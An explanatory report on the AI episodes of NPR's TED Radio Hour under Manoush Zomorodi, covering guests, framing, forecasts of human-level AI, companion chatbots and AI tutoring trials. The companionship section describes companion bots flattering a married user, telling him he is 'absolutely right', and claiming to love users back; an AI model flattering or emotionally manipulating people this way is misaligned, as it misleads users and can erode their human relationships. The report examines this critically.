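# Manoush Zomorodi's TED Radio Hour episodes on AI since ChatGPT

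## The programme, its host and its AI episodes since 2023

*TED Radio Hour* is a weekly American radio programme and podcast about ideas. The public broadcaster NPR makes it with TED, the non-profit behind the TED conferences. It began in April 2012, and more than 600 public radio stations now carry it. Manoush Zomorodi, a journalist who has spent much of her career on how technology affects ordinary life, has presented it since March 2020. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and from summer 2023 Zomorodi covered AI in several full episodes and shorter segments, on subjects ranging from chatbot romance to the rivalry between the United States and China.

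### From the TED stage to the radio

The show draws on TED Talks, short recorded lectures from TED conferences. RNZ's *TED Radio Hour*, the New Zealand public broadcaster's page introducing the show, describes 18-minute talks and a conference line-up of more than fifty speakers over four days. The radio team chooses talks and groups them under a theme, usually with three or four speakers per episode. Listeners hear excerpts from each talk, then Zomorodi's interview with the speaker about it, and sometimes the team's own reporting.

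A segment from August 2023 with Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who studies how to teach machines common sense, is a fair example. It was the third part of an hour called "Cuts Both Ways", about strengths that turn into weaknesses, and the other two guests discussed parenting and mental health. Zomorodi also talked with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for the segment, according to NPR's *the not so intelligent side of artificial intelligence* (2023). AI therefore had roughly a third of the hour, and the theme largely determined in advance that it would be presented as something useful with a bad side.

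TED therefore chooses many of the show's guests. It looks for speakers who can explain one idea to a general audience in under twenty minutes, which probably suits founders and professors with a book out better than, say, an official who enforces the rules on hiring software. The talks can also be old by the time they air. The environmental researcher Karen Bakker gave her talk a few months before her death in August 2023. Going by the episode feed of NPR's *TED Radio Hour*, the show first featured her in March 2024, in an hour about natural and artificial intelligence, and NPR ran that hour again in January 2026. By then the talk was about two and a half years old, which hardly matters for one about animal language but would matter a great deal for one about what chatbots can do.

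The team sometimes departs from the formula. In December 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, was the only guest for a full hour, so only Zomorodi was there to challenge him. A year later, NPR's technology reporter John Ruwitch was one of three guests in an hour on AI politics. That hour included an on-stage interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in which the questions came from Chris Anderson, who had led TED for 25 years, rather than from Zomorodi.

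### Manoush Zomorodi

Zomorodi reported and produced for BBC News and Thomson Reuters before moving to the New York station WNYC, where she presented *Note to Self* from 2013 to 2018. She described it as "the tech show about being human". It covered information overload, sexting, eavesdropping gadgets and Facebook's data on its users, and she often enlisted listeners in experiments on their own habits. Her book *Bored and Brilliant* (2017) argues for letting the mind wander. Her TED Talk on the same theme has had more than six million views, according to her NPR biography, *Manoush Zomorodi*.

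She brought the method with her to NPR. In autumn 2023 she ran *Body Electric*, a six-part series on what screens do to the body, with researchers at Columbia University. More than 20,000 listeners tried to work movement breaks into their day, and the last part ended on screen time in an age of AI. This background suggests she would approach AI from the user's side, asking what it does to a person's attention, friendships or job, and the subjects of the 2024 and 2025 episodes mostly fit that. NPR describes her interest as "how technology and business are transforming humanity", which allows for good changes as well as bad, so she shouldn't be taken for a technophobe.

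### The episodes

The table lists episodes and segments in which AI was a stated subject or NPR invited a guest for their work on it. The dates and most of the guests come from NPR's episode lists. The table is not exhaustive, and any missing episodes are most likely from the second half of 2024, the first half of 2025 or the summer of 2026.

| First aired | Episode | Guests on AI or related technology | Repeat |
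|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Aug 2023 | Cuts Both Ways | Yejin Choi, computer scientist | |
| 26 Jan 2024 | Brain Hacks | Nita Farahany, legal scholar and AI ethicist | |
| 8 Mar 2024 | Natural Intelligence: What we and AI can learn from nature | Frances Chance, computational neuroscientist; Karen Bakker, environmental researcher | 16 Jan 2026 |
| 10 May 2024 | Our Tech has a Climate Problem | Sasha Luccioni and Sims Witherspoon, AI researchers | |
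| 9 Jul 2024 | Body Electric: If a bot relationship FEELS real, should we care that it's not? | Sherry Turkle, sociologist and psychologist | |
| 2 Aug 2024 | How our relationships are changing in the age of 'artificial intimacy' | Sherry Turkle; Artur Sychov, founder of Somnium Space | |
| 20 Dec 2024 | AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman shares his vision for the future of AI | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | |
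| 24 Jan 2025 | The future of our memories | Amy Kurzweil, cartoonist; Pau Aleikum Garcia, technologist | 30 Jan 2026 |
| 21 Feb 2025 | Soundtracks of our lives | Pierre Barreau, AI chief executive | 12 Dec 2025 |
| 11 Jul 2025 | Prophets of Technology: The OG influencers | Ray Kurzweil, futurist; Stewart Brand, writer | |
| 18 Jul 2025 | Prophets of Technology: Bot Believer vs. Bot Skeptic | Mustafa Suleyman; Sherry Turkle | |
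| 25 Jul 2025 | Prophets of Technology: The Biotech Visionaries | Jennifer Doudna, biochemist; Tom Oxley, neurologist; Nita Farahany | |
| 29 Aug 2025 | Are the kids alright? Part 1 | AI in classrooms, among other pressures on children | |
| 3 Oct 2025 | How companies use AI to choose who gets hired and fired | Hilke Schellmann, journalist | |
| 19 Dec 2025 | Who is really shaping the future of AI? | Alvin Wang Graylin, technology entrepreneur; John Ruwitch, NPR; Sam Altman, OpenAI | |
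| 3 Apr 2026 | Could AI help us, not replace us? | Tom Gruber, co-creator of Siri; Priya Lakhani, CENTURY Tech; Vlad Tenev, Robinhood | |
| 12 Jun 2026 | How predictions took over our lives | Carissa Véliz, philosopher | |

The *TED Radio Hour* listing of KUOW, a Seattle station, includes a segment with Amy Kurzweil, Ray Kurzweil's daughter, about a chatbot that drew on her dead grandfather's writings. "Leaving A Mark", an hour about cave art, museums and music, appears a few entries below. It dates from November 2022, before ChatGPT, and does not feature Kurzweil, but the two are easy to confuse because both deal with what people leave behind.

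Episodes are often repeated under new titles, which makes them hard to count. The "Natural Intelligence" hour returned as "What we — and AI — can learn from nature's intelligence". "Cuts Both Ways" also seems to have a second title. NPR's *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman shares his vision for the future of AI* (2024) links to an episode on "the double-edged nature of parenting, mental health and artificial intelligence", the same three subjects as the 2023 hour.

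NPR has billed eight of the 24 people in the table as entrepreneurs, founders or chief executives. In the April 2026 hour, on whether AI will replace people, two of the three guests run technology companies and the third helped create Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Two of the 24 are journalists. Nobody in the table is a trade unionist or a legislator, and NPR bills nobody as an AI safety researcher, so the hours that deal with disaster rely heavily on people who build AI or invest in it. The critics are mostly academics from a small circle. When Choi appeared in 2023, she held a fellowship at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. NPR's *The risks of relying on AI to predict human behavior* (2026) notes that Véliz, who warned that year about using algorithms to forecast people's lives, teaches at the same institute.

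The pool of guests looks even smaller in "Prophets of Technology", a three-part series from July 2025 in which Zomorodi revisited favourite conversations and added new reporting. At least six of its seven guests had appeared on the show since 2022, and Turkle was discussing chatbots on it for the third time in about a year. Because the series reused older interviews, the "versus" in "Bot Believer vs. Bot Skeptic" may come more from the editing than from a direct debate between Suleyman and Turkle.

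Its third part is only loosely about AI. Doudna is a pioneer of gene editing, Oxley develops implants that let people operate computers with their brains, and Farahany writes about the law and ethics of brain data.

The table omits some episodes because AI is only a tool in them. The computational linguist Jeff Reed uses it to pick wolf howls out of recordings, but the October 2026 episode was about the wolves. Sara Beery hopes that Inquire, an AI tool for searching millions of wildlife photographs, will speed up conservation, according to the segment summaries on NPR's page for the producer James Delahoussaye. The same page includes a segment with the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who finds some technology developers finally ready to discuss ethics with her.

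Episodes on AI became rarer after June 2026. Between 11 September and 20 November NPR released eleven episodes, about half of them repeats, and none was devoted to AI. The closest was an epidemiologist's guide to bad health advice, including advice from chatbots. NPR was still interested in AI. In September, Inskeep (2026) announced in *'Machine Gods' explores the latest developments in the world of AI* that the network was taking on a separate show about AI by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Because the TED Radio Hour works from recorded talks, it was never well placed to follow AI news week by week, and the separate show gives it less reason to try.

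### Terms that guests use

*Generative AI* means systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. ChatGPT, which writes a new answer to whatever a user types, is the best-known example. Plenty of the AI in the table is of another kind. For example, software that ranks job applicants may not generate anything.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a *large language model*. Engineers train the model by having it guess each next word or fragment of a word in an enormous amount of text, and adjusting the numbers inside it to make the right guess more likely. After many rounds, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. In a second stage of training, people or other models grade its answers so that it learns to respond helpfully to requests. GPT-4, which Zomorodi talked to in 2023, is one such model. A few companies release *open models*, which anyone can download, run and modify.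 Speakers on the programme usually call these models "open source", and they matter in Ruwitch's account of how China competes.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do, though speakers define it differently. Ira Flatow, the host of the public radio programme Science Friday, has described it to listeners as something that could "virtually think on its own or outperform humans on any task". The second of these definitions is far more demanding than the first. Six days after the Suleyman hour, NPR corrected a statement that DeepMind, the laboratory Suleyman co-founded, had been one of the first AI companies, when it was in fact one of the first AGI companies. People had been selling narrower AI for decades before DeepMind set out to build AGI.

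*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The fear most often associated with it is *loss of control*, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An *existential risk* is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. A war that AI helped start and that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity could recover.

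### Hype, harm and catastrophe

Three framings make it possible to compare episodes that otherwise have little in common. In *hype framing*, speakers focus mainly on AI's promise or ask whether people have exaggerated it. *Harm framing* covers what AI does to people now, for instance to their jobs, relationships or learning. In *catastrophe framing*, speakers focus mainly on disaster: loss of control, misuse that kills large numbers of people, or an AI-driven war.

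This report classifies each episode by the framing that takes up most of the hour. It uses the transcript where one exists. Otherwise it relies on the title, NPR's description and the segment summaries, which makes the classification less certain. The framing depends on the question under discussion, not on the guest's answer. A discussion can therefore fall under hype framing whether the guest is an enthusiast or a debunker, and under disaster framing even if the guest thinks disaster is unlikely.

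Single segments are usually easy to classify by framing. KUOW's *TED Radio Hour* listing titles Ray Kurzweil's segment "It's only a matter of time before your mind merges with AI", which is hype framing whether or not he turns out to be right. Schellmann's segment on hiring software is harm framing.

The December 2025 episode is harder to classify. NPR opened its description by asking whether "the hype" was a bubble or a revolution, but two of the three segments are about disaster, so this report lists the episode under catastrophe. According to KUOW's summary, Graylin expects AI to bring either humanity's "demise" or an era of abundance, and calls for an end to the arms race between the United States and China. KUOW titled the other segment "What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios", although Altman thinks the rewards outweigh the risks.

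People disagree sharply about how much of each a broadcaster should offer. In *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), an interview on the Boston public radio station WBUR, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick complained that public discussion dwells too much on possible catastrophes and too little on making the technology work for people. Judging by the titles in the table, his complaint largely doesn't apply to *TED Radio Hour*.

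## How capable AI is: common sense, forecasts and human-level intelligence

By the summer of 2023, GPT-4 had passed the bar exam. Yejin Choi, then a professor at the University of Washington, thought people were reading too much into this. In her August 2023 segment, she discussed why a system that could pass the bar exam would struggle with simple common sense, a question NPR put at the top of its page. Two years later, Zomorodi devoted part of an episode to Ray Kurzweil, who has said since 1999 that machines will match people by 2029. Choi and Kurzweil could both be right, since machines that lacked common sense in 2023 might still match people by 2029, but they disagree about whether more computing power will be enough to get there.

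### Choi and the drying clothes

Choi, in *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, the TED Talk behind the segment, described GPT-4's wrong answers to questions that a child could manage. She asked how long thirty pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours. GPT-4's answer was thirty hours, but clothes dry at the same time, so with enough line the answer is still five. She also asked whether cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass would cause a flat tyre. GPT-4 rated this highly likely, although the nails are under the bridge. Finally, she asked how to measure six litres of water with a six-litre jug and a twelve-litre jug. Filling the six-litre jug would have been enough, but GPT-4 gave a long series of pourings that supposedly left six litres in a jug it had just emptied.

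In the first two cases, the wording suggests the wrong answer. The two fives suggest a proportion, and nails in a text about bicycles almost always go with punctures. To get the right answer, one has to picture the scene using facts that people rarely write down because everybody knows them. Choi compared these unspoken rules to dark matter, which is invisible but affects everything we can see.

Choi needed only to show that such errors occurred. Three answers picked for a talk can't establish an error rate, and she didn't offer one. People who hire a lawyer assume that someone who passed the bar can also do laundry, but the same inference failed for GPT-4.

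Her three concerns about very large models were mostly about who controls them. Only a few companies can afford to train them, which concentrates power. Researchers outside those companies can't examine the models, so the public depends on the companies for safety. Training also has a large carbon footprint. She discussed common sense separately but linked it to safety too, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills people for raw material. She argued that a rule against killing people wouldn't be enough, because the AI might then kill all the trees. Nobody can list every such exception in advance, and people don't need the list because they have common sense.

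Choi wanted smaller models that learn human norms directly. Her teams were building open collections of everyday facts and moral judgements that anyone could inspect and correct, whereas companies kept their own hand-made training material secret. They were also working on symbolic knowledge distillation, a method that extracts a very large language model's knowledge of everyday life as statements people can read and check, then uses these to train a much smaller model. The method still requires somebody to build the very large model first. Choi told Chris Anderson, who questioned her on stage, that smaller wasn't always better and that there was probably a right amount of scale, beyond which some other ingredient would matter more.

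Anderson asked Choi how a child gets common sense if not through more input and some feedback, which is roughly how a chatbot gets it. Choi answered that children form hypotheses and test them on the world. He also doubted her comparison of scaling to adding an inch at a time to the world's tallest building in the hope of reaching the Moon, because to most users the progress had felt breathtaking. Choi conceded that scale did bring real learning and said nobody yet knew whether it would be enough. But even if it were, she asked, would people want models that only a few companies could create and own? That objection doesn't depend on GPT-4's mistakes.

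Zomorodi tried GPT-4 herself for the segment, but NPR's note on the conversation doesn't include her questions or the model's answers. Judging by the question at the top of the page, she probably wanted listeners to hear for themselves the mix of fluency and blunders that Choi described. NPR later re-aired the episode, so some listeners may have heard about GPT-4's limitations after newer models were out.

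### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil, a computer scientist and inventor at Google, was 77 when he appeared in the first part of "Prophets of Technology" in July 2025. His best-known forecast is that artificial general intelligence will match and even exceed human intelligence by 2029. NPR's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), a written story drawn from the episode, traces this forecast to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

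Kurzweil explained the 2029 date in a speech in Barcelona in March 2025, which is reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a collection of his recent talks. In the early 1980s he tracked the price of computing to time his inventions and noticed that it followed a smooth curve. By his figures, the amount of calculation a dollar buys, after inflation, has grown 75 quadrillion times since 1939, or about 56 doublings at roughly one every eighteen months. The curve held through a world war and four kinds of hardware, from electromechanical relays to integrated circuits, and he extended it to 2029. Stanford held a conference on the prediction in 2000. As Kurzweil remembers it, about 80 per cent of the several hundred experts who attended agreed that human-level AI would come, but they expected it to take a hundred years.

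Kurzweil's argument is weakest where it moves from calculation to intelligence. The curve tracks how much computing a dollar buys, but it doesn't show how much a mind needs or whether anybody will know what program to run. Kurzweil replies that software has improved too, and that the two gains multiply. Choi would say that nobody can take this for granted. Still, Kurzweil's date now looks much more plausible than the hundred years he attributes to the other experts, and by 2025 he could point out that some people expected human-level AI even sooner than he did.

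Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will connect people's brains to the cloud, and that people won't be able to tell whether a thought came from their own neurons or from a computer. He expects what he calls the Singularity by 2045, when human intelligence, merged with AI, will have grown so much that nobody today can picture the result. In October 2024, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why this should take another sixteen years after human-level AI. Kurzweil said that people have to merge with the machines first, and he rejected the idea of a sudden explosion in which AI rewrites itself overnight. His forecast is hard to test because his figures for the growth in intelligence differ by a factor of a thousand. In Barcelona he spoke of a millionfold expansion, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him promising a billionfold one by the same year.

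He also told Zomorodi that he had "actually overcome" his diabetes and heart disease. His example was an external artificial pancreas, which measures his glucose and works out how much insulin he needs. He offered this as a step towards "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. In Barcelona he predicted that this would come around 2032. By his own estimate, medical progress now gives back about four months a year, so the rate would have to triple. One man's well-managed diabetes is weak evidence that it will, and the device treats his diabetes without curing it, so he must keep wearing it.

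NPR said that the guests in the series would discuss what they had got right and wrong, but its published pages on Kurzweil mention only what he got right. The story on living indefinitely says that many of his "wild ideas and predictions come true", and NPR's *It's only a matter of time before your mind merges with AI* (2025) calls him famous for accurate predictions about portable computing and AI. NPR's staff wrote these words, which are not necessarily Zomorodi's own verdict, though she was one of the episode's two editors. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that Kurzweil gave himself 86 per cent in 2010 and that some independent estimates were much lower. The score depends heavily on how generously the marker, in this case Kurzweil himself, treats predictions that came half true or a few years late.

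Stewart Brand, the other guest in the hour, is harder to score because NPR presents him more as an influence than as a forecaster. He founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for the 1960s counterculture, and co-founded The WELL, an early online community. NPR's *From hippies to techies, Stewart Brand is the 20th century's top "influencer"* (2025) says that he inspired a generation of hippies and coders, including Steve Jobs, and "helped build the future we live in". It mentions no dated prediction by him and no position on AI. Zomorodi's team had already devoted a full hour to his life and career in September 2022, according to NPR (2022). He seems to be included to show how ideas about technology spread, so the hour has only one real forecaster, Kurzweil, and, by NPR's account, nobody who argues with him.

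### What Altman said was missing

Kurzweil sets a very high bar for 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that an AI must "do everything that any human being can do". Sam Altman used a more practical test when Anderson interviewed him at TED in April 2025. Anderson said ChatGPT already felt like a general intelligence, since he could ask it anything and get an intelligent answer, and asked why it didn't count as AGI.

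Altman named three things it lacked, in remarks that aired eight months later in NPR's *Who is really shaping the future of AI?* (2025). It didn't keep learning, so it couldn't set out to get better at something it was bad at. It couldn't discover new science and update its understanding. And it lacked the ability to do any job a person can do at a computer, for instance by taking on a task, searching the web, calling someone, looking through the user's files and finishing the work.

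The first two items are close to what Choi told Anderson in 2023, when she said that children learn by forming ideas and trying them out on the world, so the head of OpenAI and one of the sharper critics of its methods more or less agreed on this point. None of the items concerns the quality of single answers, which had impressed Anderson and which Choi had tested. In the December hour, Zomorodi defined AGI more loosely than either of them, as "AI that's as smart as us". She introduced the interview as a conversation from earlier in the year but didn't revisit the list, although it could have become outdated in eight months.

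### The position in late 2026

Asking a current model about the drying clothes would prove little, because TED released Choi's talk as a podcast in June 2023 and the answer may be in the model's training data. Choi had already objected to fixing such mistakes by training models on similar questions, because people don't need that practice to get one right.

Unfamiliar puzzles are a fairer test. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The designers looked for puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge but that are hard for AI, the same gap Choi pointed to. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, May 2025). Newer models have scored far higher.

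A model could master coloured-grid puzzles and still misjudge a question about laundry, a bridge or a person's feelings. Even so, fast progress on unfamiliar puzzles makes Choi's "moonshot" look much nearer than she suggested. That progress doesn't settle her argument about scale, because AI companies changed their training methods as well as the size of their models. She had allowed for something like that when she told Anderson that the winning recipe might combine scale with other ideas.

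The discovery gap has narrowed the most of Altman's three, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had left open. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step. Biologists have to wait for experiments, so progress in biology may well be slower.

AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, can now search the web, read a user's files, and write and run software. This covers much of Altman's example of office work, but his standard was any job that a person can do at a computer. Agents can do many of those jobs well, but they still can't do all of them.

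Kurzweil's standard for 2029 is even higher, because it also includes everything people do away from a computer. A system could close all three of Altman's gaps and still not meet it.

Continuous learning seems to be the least resolved of the three. A chatbot can keep notes on a user and look things up, but its makers generally still improve the underlying model by training it again and releasing a new version. This also limits the progress on discovery, because Altman asked for a system that would discover something and then update its own understanding. A model that proves a theorem normally won't have the result available in a later session unless someone gives it the proof.

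## Whether AI helps people or takes their place: companionship, school and work

Altman's test for AGI concerned jobs done at a computer, but Mustafa Suleyman expects AI to fill more personal roles too, including friend and partner. The July 2025 episode "Bot Believer vs. Bot Skeptic" featured him and Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who published her first book on people's relationships with computers in 1984. She thinks chatbot friendships teach people the wrong lessons about human ones. Zomorodi had interviewed the two guests separately in 2024, according to NPR's *A tech CEO and a psychologist weigh in on AI chatbots* (2025), and her team put the conversations side by side.

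### A friend that asks for nothing

Suleyman thinks everyone will soon have a personal AI companion that books holidays, gives advice and writes software, and that it will come to seem as ordinary as a smartphone. In his TED Talk he imagined one AI organising a get-together for an elderly neighbour and another helping someone make sense of a difficult diagnosis. He told Zomorodi that his own product, Microsoft's assistant Copilot, doesn't judge people for asking a stupid question, even three times. He said its manner was influenced by nonviolent communication, a way of talking that avoids blame, and that it had "a little bit of kindness and empathy".

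He also warned that the buttons, colours and wording of software steer what people do, so its makers should think hard about the consequences beforehand. Turkle would agree with much of this. "There is no such thing as just a tool," she told Zomorodi, according to MIT News. But Suleyman's remedy leaves it to companies like his own to consider the consequences. Microsoft gives money to NPR, which disclosed this below its written version of the episode.

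Turkle studies what she calls "artificial intimacy", people's attachments to machines that claim to care about them. In the 1990s she studied Furbies, Tamagotchis and other toys that seemed to need looking after. More recently she interviewed hundreds of chatbot users, trying to listen without ridicule. One woman had ChatGPT write all her love letters and felt that they expressed her real feelings better than anything she could write herself.

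Turkle's main example was a man in a stable marriage whose wife was busy with work and children. He exchanged messages with an avatar, a sexy young woman on his screen, who flirted with him and told him he was absolutely right. He felt accepted and told her things he was ashamed to tell anyone else. Turkle sees a trap in this because she believes people learn empathy by being vulnerable with each other, and he risks nothing with an avatar that never needs anything from him and can't be hurt. As he gets used to the avatar, he may start to measure people against it and find their demands excessive. One of her interviewees already described the friction of ordinary relationships as "just too much stress".

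Knowing that the bot is a program doesn't seem to protect people. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), Turkle said that many users find "pretend empathy" fairly satisfying even though they realise it isn't authentic. They told her that, unlike people, a chatbot doesn't disappoint or judge them.

Her argument is weakest where it moves from people's relationships with bots to their relationships with each other. Her interviews are good evidence of what users feel, but much weaker evidence that the bot changed them, because someone who turns to an avatar may already have been tired of human company.

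### What Zomorodi asked

NPR's written version of the July hour gives Suleyman's answers without Zomorodi's questions. Her questions to Turkle appear in NPR's *How AI Is Changing Our Relationships* (2024), a repeat of their *Body Electric* interview. They are tougher on Turkle than readers might expect from a sympathetic host, given the label "skeptic".

Zomorodi had tried the bots first. A life coach bot gave her basic advice in a calm voice, and a friend bot that looked about fifteen asked whether she had been busy with "adulting stuff". A therapy bot won her over. Its questions gave her visceral relief, and unlike with her past therapists, she didn't worry about boring it or wasting her money. Her producer, Katie Monteleone, later realized that part of its appeal was the breathing sounds it made in the pauses. Monteleone knew it had no lungs but noticed she had been thinking of it as human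 anyway.

Zomorodi, playing devil's advocate, asked Turkle whether it would be good if the avatar's praise made the married man less stressed, healthier and nicer to his family. Turkle said yes, and that this was why the story was complicated. Users do tell her that they are nicer to their wives, but they say this is because they now ask less of them. Whether that is an improvement probably depends on what they used to ask for.

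Zomorodi pressed Turkle on whether it matters that bots aren't real if they help people live longer, for example by reminding them to take their medicine or helping them stop smoking. Turkle's answer was more moderate than her reputation suggests. She uses two meditation apps herself and did not want to ban programs that help someone reframe a job loss. But she objected to bots that say "I love you back" or invent a life story, and she wanted companies to remove those features.

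This narrows her disagreement with Suleyman considerably. An assistant that patiently explains a diagnosis would mostly pass her test, but not one that presents itself as a friend or partner. They still disagree about empathy, since Suleyman applies the word to Copilot and Turkle thinks no machine can have empathy.

In her closing remarks, Zomorodi worried about how companion apps make money, which Turkle had barely mentioned. She cited a finding by the non-profit Mozilla that the apps set off an average of 2,600 trackers a minute to collect users' data. Most of the companies also said they could pass information to the police without a court order. She thought that bots might, at best, help people become healthier and emotionally stronger, but that users would need some experience of love, loss and setting boundaries before they could handle so much fake sympathy. If she is right, the apps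 are especially unsuitable for teenagers, who have had less of that experience.

### Talking to Fred

Amy Kurzweil's grandfather Fred, a musician, died before she could meet him, but her father, Ray Kurzweil, kept Fred's papers. NPR (2023) reported that the family digitised thousands of them, including lecture notes, love letters and job applications, to build a chatbot they called Fredbot. Ray said he had done it because he missed his father, and that the bot's answers resembled what he remembered Fred saying. Amy, a cartoonist, told the story in a graphic memoir and then in the January 2025 segment *How one artist used AI to preserve her grandfather's legacy* (NPR, 2025).

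Suleyman would probably like Fredbot. He expects the next wave of technology to help people create things, whereas the internet mainly gave them access to information. Fredbot led to a book by Amy and made use of an archive that was otherwise boxes in a storage unit.

Turkle would presumably repeat that the bot has no mind. Fredbot can't be glad to have a granddaughter, or object to how she draws him. But Turkle's main worry hardly applies to Amy, who had no relationship with Fred for the bot to displace and no chance of starting one. Ray's case is closer to what worries Turkle, because he had known Fred and wanted to talk to him again. Even so, people wrote and kept those letters for human reasons, and the family could always check the bot against the boxes of letters, while a user of a commercial companion has nothing similar to check.

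### Do companion bots make people less lonely?

Zomorodi asked Turkle about a survey of students who used Replika, a companion app. Three per cent said, unprompted, that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The result is hard to dismiss, but it relies on self-reports, and the survey had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use the app.

Experiments give better evidence of short-term relief. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion bot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The effect recurred each day for a week.

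A longer trial was less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether each person typed or talked and what kind of conversation they had. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the bot, and they socialised less. But people chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have been as much a cause of heavy use as a result of it.

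Suleyman can fairly claim that the comfort is real. Turkle's prediction is about how people's expectations of each other change over years, and a four-week trial is too short to test it.

### Gruber's humanistic AI

Zomorodi returned to the subject in April 2026 with an hour-long episode on whether AI helps people or replaces them. The description of NPR's *Could AI help us, not replace us?* (2026) presents this as a choice humanity now has to make, and advertises a philosophy (Tom Gruber's), a test case and a glimpse of the future of work.

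Gruber co-created Siri, sold it to Apple in 2010 and stayed there for eight years. He set out his idea of "humanistic AI" in a 2017 TED Talk. MacStories' *Siri's Co-Creator Shares His Vision for the Future of AI* quotes his definition: "artificial intelligence designed to meet human needs by collaborating and augmenting people". On this view, a designer should start from something a person is trying to do and build a machine that helps them do it better, rather than start from the person's job and try to automate it.

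The same software can both help people and replace them. If an AI tutor lets one teacher look after sixty pupils instead of thirty, it has augmented that teacher, but the school may then decide that it needs fewer teachers. Gruber's principle gives designers a goal, but the head teacher or the finance director decides how to use the product and may have other aims.

All three guests had a commercial interest in the answer. Tom Gruber says on his website that he uses humanistic AI to choose which companies to advise. Priya Lakhani runs CENTURY Tech, which sells AI learning software to schools, and Vlad Tenev runs the trading app Robinhood. Turkle was planning a book on chatbots when she spoke to Zomorodi, but she said that the companies behind them had not consulted her. These interests don't make the guests wrong, but the episode included nobody whose living depended on AI not replacing them,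 such as a teacher or a call-centre worker.

### AI in the classroom

Lakhani's segment was apparently the "test case". Software like hers uses pupils' answers to select what each one studies next, and shows teachers where pupils are struggling. Such software fits Gruber's definition well as long as the teacher stays in charge.

Victor Riparbelli made a much bolder claim in the NPR segment *Will AI avatars eventually teach our kids?* (August 2025). He is the chief executive of Synthesia, which sells video lessons presented by lifelike AI avatars, and investors valued the company at more than $2 billion that January. He predicted that people would one day see reading and writing as we now see hieroglyphs. He also predicted that every pupil would talk through lessons with a personal avatar, perhaps one that looked like a favourite athlete, and that the avatar would tell the teacher how much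 the pupil had understood. He called this one of the "greatest equalizers" ever seen.

He said that people learn better from video and audio than from text, but his evidence was weak. He pointed to the popularity of YouTube tutorials and podcasts, which shows that people like these formats but doesn't show that they learn more from them.

The segment also included Dominique Jones, an eighth-grade teacher in Alexandria, Virginia, who said that no video or robot could replace a teacher because students depend heavily on human contact. She had relied on video lessons during the pandemic and had never had so many F's in her grade book. That isn't a clean test of AI teaching, since her students were also stuck at home, and a recorded lesson can't answer questions as an avatar can. She also worried that students want quick answers to everything and will lose the ability to analyse. Riparbelli replied,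 in effect, that schools should let people experiment to find out what works.

Beijing's schools have begun teaching children *about* AI. According to NPR, all of them added it to their computer classes in autumn 2025. In the December 2025 episode, John Ruwitch, who spoke mainly about the rivalry between the United States and China, told Zomorodi about visiting an elementary school there that October. The ten-year-olds he met were learning roughly how people make AI and using it to produce pictures, though he said the lessons weren't in-depth. Their parents supported the lessons because they thought that AI was coming whatever they did, and that their children would have no future without understanding it. Ruwitch was describing the hopes of families at one school, and it is too early to say whether the lessons helped.

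Three randomised trials from 2026 come much closer to testing what Riparbelli and Lakhani sell, although neither of the two school trials used their products. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Pupils there typically gain less than that in a year, so the comparison reflects their slow usual progress as much as the tutor's effect. Teachers led the sessions, so the trial tested the tutor and teacher together.

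Sal Khan isn't among the guests in the table, but *MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle on the psychological impacts of bot relationships* (Zomorodi, Monteleone and colleagues, 2024) linked to his TED Talk on how AI could save education. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, the free website of lessons and exercises he founded, with an AI tutor added. The gains were small, and about the same as Khan Academy produces without the AI. Students seldom opened the tutor, so the trial is good evidence of what happens when a school offers children a tutor, but provides little evidence of what the tutor could do for a child who used it every day.

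Giving students an AI tutor seems to have done harm at a US university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors and found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Jones would probably suspect that students let the tutor do their thinking and then struggled without it. The result isn't directly comparable with the Sierra Leone trial's, because that trial measured maths scores, while a final grade covers a whole course and includes the instructor's judgement.

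These results most plausibly mean that the teacher matters at least as much as the software. The best result came where teachers ran the sessions, though the trials also differed in country, age group and subject, and the company that makes the tutor published that result. This supports Lakhani's kind of product and weakens the case for a personal avatar that children use alone.

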